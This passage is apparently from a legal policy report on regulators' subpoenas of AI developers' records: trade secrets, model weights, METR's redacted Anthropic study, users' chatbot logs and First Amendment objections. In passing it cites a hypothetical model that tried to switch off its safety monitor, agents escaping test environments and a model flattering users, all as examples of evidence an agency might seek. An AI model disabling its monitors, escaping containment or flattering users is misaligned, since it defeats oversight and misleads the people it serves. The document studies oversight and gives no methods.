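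Under the Trade Secrets Act, any federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year. A company can't sue under the Act, but in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court allowed a company to argue in court that an agency's decision to release its information was unlawful.

Agencies other than the FTC may have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), where a South Dakota newspaper had sought each grocery store's takings from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily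 and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether a company without such an assurance would also be protected.

*Argus Leader* makes it easier for developers to keep their records from journalists. Developers can also use it to withhold records that would mainly embarrass them, because they no longer have to prove that disclosing a failed safety test, for example, would help their competitors. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required a showing that disclosure would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

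Protection is less uniform in state investigations. Neither the Trade Secrets Act nor the federal public-records law applies to state officials. When 42 states join one investigation, as they did against OpenAI in June 2026, a developer has to consider 42 sets of public-records rules or negotiate one confidentiality agreement that all the states will sign.

### Can a company claim payment for a lost secret?

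The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It had submitted the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as required before it could sell the pesticides. The law let the EPA use some of this data when it considered competitors' products, and reveal some of it to the public.

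Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the EPA broke that guarantee. It had no claim for earlier data, because nobody had promised to keep them secret, or for later data, because it chose to submit them knowing how the EPA might use them, in return for the right to sell its pesticides.

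A developer would probably fail if it argued that an agency takes its property merely by reading its records in confidence, because a trade secret keeps its value as long as competitors don't learn it. The argument would be much stronger if the agency published the secret, especially if it had obtained the secret by subpoena, because the recipient of a subpoena has no choice and gets no licence in return. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies submit ingredient lists that the state could then publish.

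*Monsanto* also limits what a company can get if it wins. The Supreme Court would not stop the EPA from using the data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress passed an AI law that clearly stated which test results a regulator could publish, developers would find it hard to claim that they had expected those results to stay secret. A claim for compensation is also poorly suited to theft, because the government does not usually "take" property when hackers steal it from an agency's computers.

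### Model weights and dangerous findings

These laws mostly deter officials from publishing secrets on purpose, and they do less to deter intruders. In 2015 the government's personnel agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Even when a leak is deliberate, punishing the leaker doesn't make the information secret again. An IRS contractor who gave journalists the tax information of thousands of wealthy people went to prison in 2024, but what the journalists had published remained public.

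For most business records, a small risk of a leak is tolerable. A leaked email about a release date might embarrass a developer and lose it some money. Leaked model weights would let the thief run the model, remove its safeguards and make unlimited copies, which the company could not recover. Other people might suffer most of the harm, and a *Monsanto* payment to the company would not compensate them.

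Findings about dangerous capabilities, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, could be hazardous even if they had no commercial value. Trade-secret law protects the owner's interests, so it doesn't stop an owner who no longer cares about secrecy from publishing. The public-records law also exempts law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. That exemption would fit such a transcript better, but it only lets an agency refuse a request and doesn't require the agency to store the transcript on a secure computer.

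Confidentiality rules are probably adequate for memos, messages and most test scores, but not for weights or the most hazardous transcripts. An agency needs a way to examine those without taking a complete copy. Charnock and colleagues describe several methods from other fields. In patent cases, for example, experts read an opponent's source code on a secured computer at the offices of the opponent's lawyers, take no copies away and leave a record of every inspection. Companies planning a merger sometimes share sensitive information only in an isolated room or computer system, and health researchers may have to submit their results for screening before exporting them.

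| Method | What investigators can do | What could still leak | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Read records, or perhaps query a model, on the developer's machines | Notes and memories | Privacy, because the developer may see what they open |
| Restricted copying | Take away agreed excerpts | The excerpts | Some context, unless they can return for more |
| Redaction | Keep a copy with passages removed | Anything the developer forgot to remove | Any evidence in the missing passages |

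On-site review is the best of the three for weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that with remote access, an attacker who steals an evaluator's login details might be able to copy the weights or tamper with the model. But on-site review can reveal what a law enforcement agency suspects, because the developer can log every file the agency's investigators open. A judge could reduce that problem by letting a neutral person keep the log.

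In *Texaco*, the D.C. Circuit refused to make FTC staff travel to the gas producers' offices to read documents, out of concern for the expense and inconvenience to the agency. A developer that wanted on-site review could try to distinguish the case by offering to pay for the room and the travel, and by arguing that theft of its weights would endanger outsiders, unlike theft of gas reserve estimates. The argument about danger would be harder to apply to its managers' emails.

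Restricted copying suits transcripts that contain hazardous instructions. Investigators could read the whole transcript on site and take away a version that omits the instructions but shows what the tester asked, whether the model helped and how the developer scored the answer. The agency would still have enough evidence to show that managers had received a bad result. If the case later depended on whether the instructions would work, a judge could let experts examine them under seal.

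The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains similar terms. It would let developers require auditors to work on their premises and limit copying. An agency can agree to such terms without a new statute. FTC staff could settle them with a developer's lawyers at the meeting required before the developer can file a petition to quash.

These arrangements also affect what agencies can get from outside evaluators in other investigations. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't let an evaluator refuse a valid subpoena for its copy of a developer's records. Charnock and colleagues use the Capital One ruling to warn developers of that risk. But an evaluator that worked on the developer's machines and took no records away can provide only its notes and recollections.

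### What Anthropic redacted

Redaction is the riskiest method for the reader if the developer alone chooses what to remove. The clearest example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

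Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They included estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could list these categories, and it had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

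Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, and arguably also about safety if faster competitors would leave less time to make models safe. It is a plausible reason to redact an estimate of algorithmic progress, which could help a competitor see where to look for gains. Outsiders cannot check whether it justifies every redaction.

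An earlier risk report shows what readers can miss when they see only the public version. Anthropic published the report in August 2026, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version.

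The public sentence left out how close Anthropic might be to a figure that mattered, but it was consistent with the company's central estimate, so the omission is weak evidence of deception. Only someone with both versions could have noticed what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

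A developer with a right to redact does not always withhold much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review relied on a single internal report, while the later study drew on detailed research data that competitors would value much more.

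Anthropic has also refused to show the full study to legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for an unredacted copy in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter on December 4 that the redacted information was too commercially sensitive to give the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) accepted the same day that the need for secrecy might justify not publishing the material, but said it did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

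US law on administrative subpoenas generally supports Byrne's position. If an agency had authority over the subject, Anthropic could ask for strict handling rules but could not redact material just because it might help a competitor. An agency would also be freer than METR to challenge redactions. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged it could lose future access to companies by criticising them. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. An agency with a valid demand for those records could have insisted on them.

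The public might still learn very little. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. An FTC investigator's judgement would be no easier to check than METR's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, partly so that legislators can see the full study. Congress can publish what it obtains, but the FTC generally cannot. If the FTC had demanded the private August report in an investigation, it could have compared the two versions as METR did. Section 21 would still have barred it from publishing the 1.97 figure unless Anthropic consented or the figure became evidence in a case.

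## Do users' conversations in the records need a warrant?

Police who want a named person's chatbot conversations probably need a warrant. The law is much less settled when a regulator investigating a developer wants to read conversations from thousands of users who are not suspected of anything.

Many safety records don't raise this problem because they contain no users' conversations. Northlake's staff wrote the prompts when they tested whether model X would switch off its monitor, so the transcripts are ordinary business records, which an agency can subpoena under *Oklahoma Press*. But a developer may train a model on customers' conversations, build tests from them, or keep them in the log of an incident in which a chatbot harmed somebody. If the FTC asked Northlake for evidence that X flattered users, the FTC could receive their messages about illnesses, debts and marriages.

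### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment protects information that a person reasonably expects to keep private. The Supreme Court has made a large exception, the third-party doctrine, for information that people voluntarily give to companies. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer could not object when the government obtained his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. A chatbot user sends every word to the developer, so a court that followed those decisions literally would give the conversation no constitutional protection.

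In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The records revealed far more about his life than cheques would have. The Court also thought he had not truly chosen to share them, because people can hardly live without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six justices concluded that taking Chatrie's location data was a search, rejecting the government's argument that it was not one because the data covered only two hours and came from a service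 he had chosen to switch on.

Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people store on Google's servers but reasonably regard as their own. She wrote that doing ordinary things on a phone does not by itself count as sharing private information under the third-party doctrine.

Justice Alito argued in dissent that an order to produce documents had historically never counted as a search. If a travel agency kept a record of a customer's trips, he wrote, a grand jury could subpoena it and the customer could not object under the Fourth Amendment. Kagan replied in a footnote that *Carpenter* had already rejected that view. An agency therefore can't avoid the Fourth Amendment's protection of a user's private records just by sending the company a subpoena instead of searching its computers.

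The holding in *Chatrie* covers only phone locations, and the Court did not overrule *Miller*. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Google searches or Amazon purchases, and the majority did not answer. Kagan tied the usual warrant requirement to searches for "evidence of a crime", which the FTC is not looking for in most of its investigations.

In May 2026, before *Chatrie* was decided, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie* makes the users' argument for privacy much stronger. Users write the messages, return to them later and can usually delete them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not with Kagan's reasoning, relied on similar control over the location records to treat them as Chatrie's property.

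The best counterargument comes from *Miller*. The bank in that case took part in its customer's transactions, and a developer likewise answers its users' messages and may train on them. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who thought that chats deserved protection but warned that the design of a service could matter. For example, a user who relied on other companies' plug-ins might have a weaker claim to privacy.

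A conversation in a user's account seems closer to an email than to a cheque. It is harder to say that a copy in a training set still belongs to the user, who can't see it, edit it or take it back.

### What the Stored Communications Act lets an agency subpoena

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data held by outside companies. As Lawfare explains, the Act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. The table follows the text of the Act as reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*.

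| What the agency wants | The least it needs under the Act | Must it tell the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, network addresses and payment details | Subpoena | No |
| Other records about the user, except the contents of messages | Court order in a criminal investigation | No |
| Messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | Warrant | No |
| Older messages, or contents held by a remote computing service | Subpoena | Yes, but it can sometimes delay |

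An agency would be unwise to rely on the last row. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain a customer's emails from his provider, even if the Act did not require one. McCutcheon (2024) argues that the power to subpoena older messages is unconstitutional after *Carpenter*. OpenAI's policy is to disclose users' content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

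A warrant requirement would restrict a civil regulator more than the police. Courts issue warrants under the Act through criminal procedure, so the FTC could not get one to investigate a misleading safety report. The SEC complained to Congress about this problem in 2013. A civil agency can instead demand messages from the person who wrote them, but only if it knows who that is.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is still open to argument. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that it does, because for over 20 years courts have treated what people send to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. Pfefferkorn notes that a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when he sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though he may have just copied a template. The Perkins Coie panellists also thought the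 Act probably applied, but acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

The Act might not protect users' conversations if the developer's terms let it train on them. It protects what a remote computing service holds on a customer's behalf only if the service isn't allowed to read it for purposes other than storage and processing. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, though the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. If that reasoning prevailed, users would lose the Act's protection for some of the records that most interest a safety regulator.

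If the Act does apply, it has no general exception for an investigation of the company itself. A message is also still the content of a communication after the user's name is deleted. A developer could therefore object to a subpoena for old conversations on the ground that the agency had not notified the users, even if the agency did not want to know who they were.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

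A private lawsuit provides the best example of how a developer might hand over conversations. *The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides eventually agreed on 20 million, and OpenAI began removing identifying details from them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business and education customers.

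OpenAI then offered to search the sample for conversations related to the plaintiffs' articles, but the plaintiffs wanted all of it. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, which would be about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample.

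OpenAI also argued that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had reasoned that conversations unrelated to the articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence. She had found three protections sufficient for users: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the data. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). The parties had not yet discussed the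 privacy terms for those conversations.

A regulator could cite this dispute as evidence that a developer can prepare a very large sample of conversations with names removed. The regulator might also have a better reason than the newspapers to want unrelated conversations, because measuring how often a model flatters its users requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't.

The rulings are weaker evidence that the government could legally make such a demand. They arose in civil discovery, where the Fourth Amendment did not limit what the newspapers could ask for, and OpenAI's objection did not rely on the Stored Communications Act. The government, unlike the newspapers, can also prosecute a user for something he told ChatGPT.

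### Does it matter whom the agency is investigating?

A regulator can reasonably argue that its inquiry has little in common with *Chatrie*. The police in that case wanted to find a robber, while the FTC would want to know whether Northlake had misled its customers, whoever they were. The FTC also couldn't show probable cause for each customer, since it wouldn't suspect any of them of wrongdoing. Even Just Security, which wants Congress to restrict administrative subpoenas, asks at a minimum for limits on agencies seeking the data of an individual they are investigating.

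A government employee can read what users wrote, whatever the reason for the demand. Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, and she rejected the idea that officials could freely take a small amount of data.

An agency can also use the data for another purpose later. Because the FTC can share its files with other agencies, a message it obtained to study flattery could become evidence against the person who wrote it. This worry about bulk data has some precedent in the Drug Enforcement Administration's use of subpoenas to collect phone records, most of which had nothing to do with any of its investigations. The Justice Department's inspector general doubted that the collection was lawful.

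The regulator's purpose is a good reason not to require probable cause against every user, but only if the regulator can't use the data against those users afterwards. Otherwise the police could rely on a civil regulator to collect conversations that they would need a warrant to demand themselves.

Users may also have nobody to make these arguments for them. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and in 2017 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Microsoft could not assert its customers' rights when challenging secret demands for their data. Northlake would have a safer objection under the Stored Communications Act, or could argue that the demand was irrelevant or too broad.

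### How to limit the exposure

Sampling works well for common behaviour. If X flattered its users in one conversation in 100, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 examples, but the same sample would almost certainly miss encouragement of self-harm that occurred in one conversation in a million. Somebody would have to search the full logs to find such rare cases. The agency might not trust Northlake to do that alone, just as the newspapers would not accept OpenAI's selection. A neutral expert could run the search on Northlake's machines and release only the matches.

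**De-identification** can remove names and phone numbers, but other details in a message may still identify its author. In the Homeland Security case, a suspect told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*, and the warrant specified the account by that prompt. Anyone who knew of such an unusual prompt could also search a de-identified sample for it and read the rest of the conversation.

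Limits on sharing records with police matter most, because they address the main way a safety inquiry could harm users. Under current law, a promise from FTC staff would be weak protection. Congress protects census answers much more strictly, barring the government from using them for anything except statistics. An AI statute could similarly allow a regulator to use the records only to study the model and the company, perhaps with an exception for an immediate threat to someone's life.

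Developers can also protect users by keeping fewer records. In July 2025 Google moved its location records from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A chatbot company that deleted conversations quickly would also protect its users, but it would destroy evidence of how its model had treated them.

**Notice** gives users a chance to object. Just Security notes that companies have no legal duty to tell customers about a subpoena, and courts sometimes forbid them to. For a large random sample, individual notice could reduce privacy, because someone would have to link each conversation back to its author. The agency could instead announce publicly which products and dates the sample covers. If it wants a particular person's conversations, it should have to tell that person first unless a judge allows a delay. The targets of Homeland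 Security's subpoenas about online critics, for instance, could go to court only after they learned of the subpoenas.

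## When can a demand be refused as retaliation or a burden on speech?

A developer can ask a judge not to enforce a demand that officials sent to harass it or to punish it for its views, even if the records are relevant and the agency followed every required step. The developer will need evidence of the officials' motive, which recipients seldom have. The First Amendment, which protects speech and association, also supports an objection that does not depend on motive, because some demands, such as one for the names of a group's donors, can scare people away from lawful activity even when the agency has good reasons.

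### Proving a bad motive

*Powell* allowed judges to look into an agency's reasons but did not settle how much a recipient must show before it can question officials about them. The Supreme Court settled that in *United States v. Clarke* (2014). The IRS was examining the tax returns of a partnership called Dynamo, which had twice agreed to give it more time. Soon after Dynamo refused a third extension, the IRS summoned four people connected with the partnership, including its chief financial officer, Michael Clarke. They argued that the IRS was punishing Dynamo for refusing and also wanted to get around the Tax Court's limits on gathering evidence.

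An appeals court held that merely accusing the IRS of bad faith entitled the four recipients to question its agents. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that a recipient must point to specific facts or circumstances that plausibly suggest bad faith. Circumstantial evidence can be enough, because a recipient will almost never have direct proof of an official's motives so early in the case. The four still lost when the case returned to the lower courts.

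*Clarke* concerns only the right to question officials. To defeat a demand, a recipient has to persuade the judge that the agency actually had an improper purpose. In a group of cases that began in 2025, judges disagreed sharply about what counts as an improper purpose.

### The subpoenas about gender-affirming care

In mid-2025 the Justice Department sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that gave minors gender-affirming care, such as puberty blockers and hormones. The department issued them under a health care statute and said it was investigating misleading drug promotion and false billing. President Trump had already signed an executive order against such care, and his attorney general had written that she wanted to end it.

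Several trial judges refused to enforce the subpoenas. In September 2025 Judge Myong Joun blocked one to Boston Children's Hospital, finding that the investigation was "motivated only by bad faith", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Stops ‘Bad Faith’ DOJ Probe of Hospital’s Gender Care* (2025). The next month Judge Jamal Whitehead in Seattle quashed one to QueerDoc, an online clinic. *Rare Rebuke*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that both judges rejected the argument that the attorney general's instruction to investigate proved a proper purpose. If it did, the government could defeat every challenge by relying on its own statements. Whitehead also counted it against the department that QueerDoc neither made nor distributed drugs, and that the department's lawyers could not explain why they were investigating it.

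In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed Whitehead in *QueerDoc, PLLC v. DOJ*. Judge Bea wrote for two of the three judges that a president may oppose a medical practice and tell his officials to enforce existing law against it. Courts presume that officials act properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise, and QueerDoc had offered only the administration's public statements and directives. Bea argued that if a president's stated views could invalidate a subpoena, the FTC could not investigate misleading gambling advertisements under a president who had campaigned against online gambling.

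Bea gave examples of what would be improper: an investigator pursuing a personal vendetta, or an agency helping a competitor of the recipient or following up a frivolous complaint to satisfy a senator. Judge Paez dissented. He thought Whitehead had ample evidence of bad faith, and that the majority had reduced judicial review to "a hollow formality". The case went back to Whitehead to decide whether the subpoena was too broad or burdensome.

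*QueerDoc* binds federal trial judges in California. Under it, OpenAI or Anthropic could not defeat an FTC demand in those courts by showing that White House officials consider AI companies reckless and want them investigated. Either company would have a stronger case with evidence that an official had singled it out because of a grudge or to help a competitor.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in New York refused to lift an order that stopped prosecutors from obtaining information about young patients there, The Advocate's *Trans kids’ medical records remain private after Trump DOJ loses again* (2026) reports. The Justice Department also dropped its appeal over a Pittsburgh children's hospital, leaving the hospital's victory in place, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops 3rd Circ. Bid For Pa. Hospital Trans Patient Info*.

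Rhode Island Hospital received contradictory orders. Law & Crime's *Mutually irreconcilable orders* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked a federal court in Texas on April 30 to enforce its subpoena. The judge ordered enforcement the same day, before anyone had filed an opposing brief. In May, a judge in Rhode Island quashed the same subpoena. The regional appeals court then declined to order the hospital to withhold the records in the meantime, partly because the Texas judge had promised to hold them, with patients' identities removed, until the appeals ended. Rhode Island Hospital's *Appellate Brief* (2026), filed in July, argues that the Texas order is void for lack of due process.

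The agency's choice of court may therefore matter as much as its motive. The FTC can ask a court to enforce a CID in any federal district where the recipient does business, and the maker of a popular chatbot probably does business in all of them.

### When the agency dislikes what the recipient said

In May 2025 the FTC sent a CID to Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group that had published an article critical of Elon Musk and his social media platform, X. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers had colluded to boycott platforms. According to an October 2025 order of the D.C. Circuit, it demanded, among other things, every study the group had made of advertising on social media and "all data sets and code" needed to replicate the results. A regulator could send an AI evaluator an almost identical request.

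Media Matters sued for retaliation. To win, a speaker generally has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the response. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that Media Matters would probably succeed and temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing the demand. Media Matters quotes her finding that the agency had likely acted with "retaliatory animus". According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC's chairman and others had publicly described the investigation as a response to "leftists" who wanted to silence conservatives.

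The D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend her order. Judge Walker, dissenting, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*. In April 2026, after settling related claims against advertisers, the FTC withdrew this demand and similar ones to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026)). That leaves developers with a preliminary ruling and an order refusing to suspend it, neither of which finally decided whether the FTC had retaliated.

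Media Matters and QueerDoc both relied heavily on officials' public statements. In QueerDoc, the statements showed that the administration wanted to end a medical treatment, which it may try to do by lawful means. The statements in Media Matters targeted the organisation's criticism, and officials may not use an investigation to penalise someone for criticising them or their allies, whatever policy they hope to advance. An AI developer would therefore have a better case if officials attacked its public statements about regulation rather than its safety record.

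Homeland Security's subpoenas about its online critics also raised retaliation claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes several. In April 2025 the department asked Google for information to help locate a Cornell doctoral student who had briefly attended a protest. Google complied before he could object. In September the department asked Meta to identify the people behind Instagram accounts that tracked immigration agents in California and Pennsylvania. The account holders went to court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the department withdrew those demands.

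By February 2026 the department had sent technology companies hundreds of such subpoenas, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*. The same page describes a challenge in a California federal court that the critic's lawyers called the fifth of its kind. After the department withdrew the subpoena, the critic told the court that he still did not know whether it had sent other demands about him. Such withdrawals also leave the next recipient with no ruling to rely on. Loney, a lawyer at the ACLU of Pennsylvania, argues that the department deliberately withdraws its subpoenas as soon as somebody challenges them, though its lawyers may instead have reviewed the demands properly only once they had to defend them.

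### First Choice and the names of donors

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit that has counselled pregnant women in New Jersey since 1985. It opposes abortion and does not refer clients for abortions. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which accused groups like First Choice of misleading the public. In 2023 he subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from First Choice, although his office had received no complaints about it.

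One request covered the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of everyone who had donated since January 2021 other than through one web page. Platkin later said he wanted to ask a sample of donors whether First Choice had misled them about its work. His theory was that pictures of parents with babies on a donation page might make people think the group provided abortions.

First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline. Several anonymous donors declared that they would have been less likely to give if they had known a hostile official might learn their names. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the subpoena had not injured First Choice because no state court had yet ordered it to hand anything over, and a divided appeals court agreed.

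On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. (Jennifer Davenport had by then succeeded Platkin.) Justice Gorsuch relied on a line of cases beginning with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court had stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists. He wrote that a demand for such names discourages people from joining or giving from the day the government makes the demand until the day it withdraws it. First Choice had therefore suffered an injury that gave it standing to sue.

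Platkin argued that his subpoena had no force until a court enforced it. Gorsuch replied that First Choice could tell its donors only that their privacy "might be protected—or it might not", and that sensible donors would take the risk seriously. Platkin had left one web page open for anonymous gifts, but this did not help his case because he was still restricting how the group could deal with its supporters. Platkin also offered to keep the names confidential. Gorsuch asked whether a promise by Alabama's attorney general to keep the membership lists to himself would have been an answer in *NAACP v. Alabama*.

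The Court did not decide whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment. New Jersey can still defend it by showing that it has an important reason to want the names and has not asked for more than it needs. California failed that test in 2021, when it demanded the names of charities' major donors. The justices also did not decide whether the threat of enforcement would have been a sufficient injury on its own, or whether the subpoena interfered with the group's right to ask for donations.

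It is also unclear how much *First Choice* helps the recipient of a federal demand. Gorsuch distinguished older cases in which the Court had made recipients of federal subpoenas wait for an enforcement action, partly because those recipients had not complained of any present injury. In *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding argues that the decision gives recipients of civil investigative demands a powerful new tool, especially if the demand burdens speech or association. Dreid's *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (2026) reports that Media Matters made a similar argument within two days of the ruling. A developer asked for test logs would struggle to make that argument, since people would not stop associating with a company because a regulator had read its test scores.

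### Is handing over records a form of speech?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and developers have begun to use that rule to challenge disclosure laws. The objection is weak against a demand for existing documents, because handing them over does not require the company to express anything new.

The closest precedent is probably *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). A professor who had been denied tenure complained of discrimination, and the EEOC subpoenaed the confidential assessments that other academics had written about her and five male colleagues. The university argued that the First Amendment protected its freedom to choose its teachers, and that reviewers would be less candid if the government might read their reports. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. A developer could similarly argue that its evaluators may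 write less frankly about a model's failures if they expect the FTC to read their notes. That could happen, but the Court did not accept the same concern as a reason for the university to withhold its records.

The compelled-speech argument is slightly stronger against a demand for new written answers, but the law has long required witnesses to answer factual questions. If the FTC asked Northlake how often model X had tried to switch off its monitor, it would be asking for a fact, not an opinion.

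A question might go too far if it makes a company describe its views on disputed political issues in terms the state has chosen. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a California reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment for this reason. Large social media companies had to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in those categories. The state then published the reports. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

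Subject matter is a better way than confidentiality to distinguish a subpoena from the law in *X Corp.* Confidentiality alone would not be enough, because the court objected to what the companies had to say as well as to publication. The FTC could use a special report order to ask a developer how many of its agents had escaped a test environment, and this would not raise the problem in *X Corp.* If the FTC asked the developer to define "ideological bias" and explain why its model's answers about abortion were or were not biased, the developer would have a serious objection. The FTC might avoid that objection by asking only for the guidelines the developer already used.

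xAI made a broader argument when it challenged California's training-data law in December 2025. The law requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they used, and xAI claimed that it compelled speech and took trade secrets without payment. A federal trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A confidential demand would be easier to defend on both grounds, since it gives competitors nothing and does not make the company address the public. It would usually ask for far more detail, however, so a developer could still argue about breadth.

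### Which of a developer's records are sensitive?

Most training and evaluation records don't reveal anyone's politics. The exceptions are worth identifying before an agency drafts its demand, because it can often get what it needs with a narrower request.

| Record | Possible First Amendment objection | A narrower request |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts, scores and training logs | Very little | None needed |
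| Rules for how a model discusses politics | Editorial choice | Rules about the harm under investigation |
| Messages about lobbying and election spending | Political association and strategy | Safety claims made to lawmakers, and the tests behind them |
| Donors to a nonprofit evaluator | Association, as in *First Choice* | Payments from the developers it evaluates |
| Names of staff who organised an open letter | Association, and fear of reprisals | The safety warnings themselves, with names removed at first |

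The fourth row could matter in the FTC's current investigation, which includes METR. The FTC has a plausible reason to ask whether an evaluator takes money from the companies it assesses, but much less reason to ask for the names of individual supporters. If the FTC did ask for those names, METR could cite *First Choice*.

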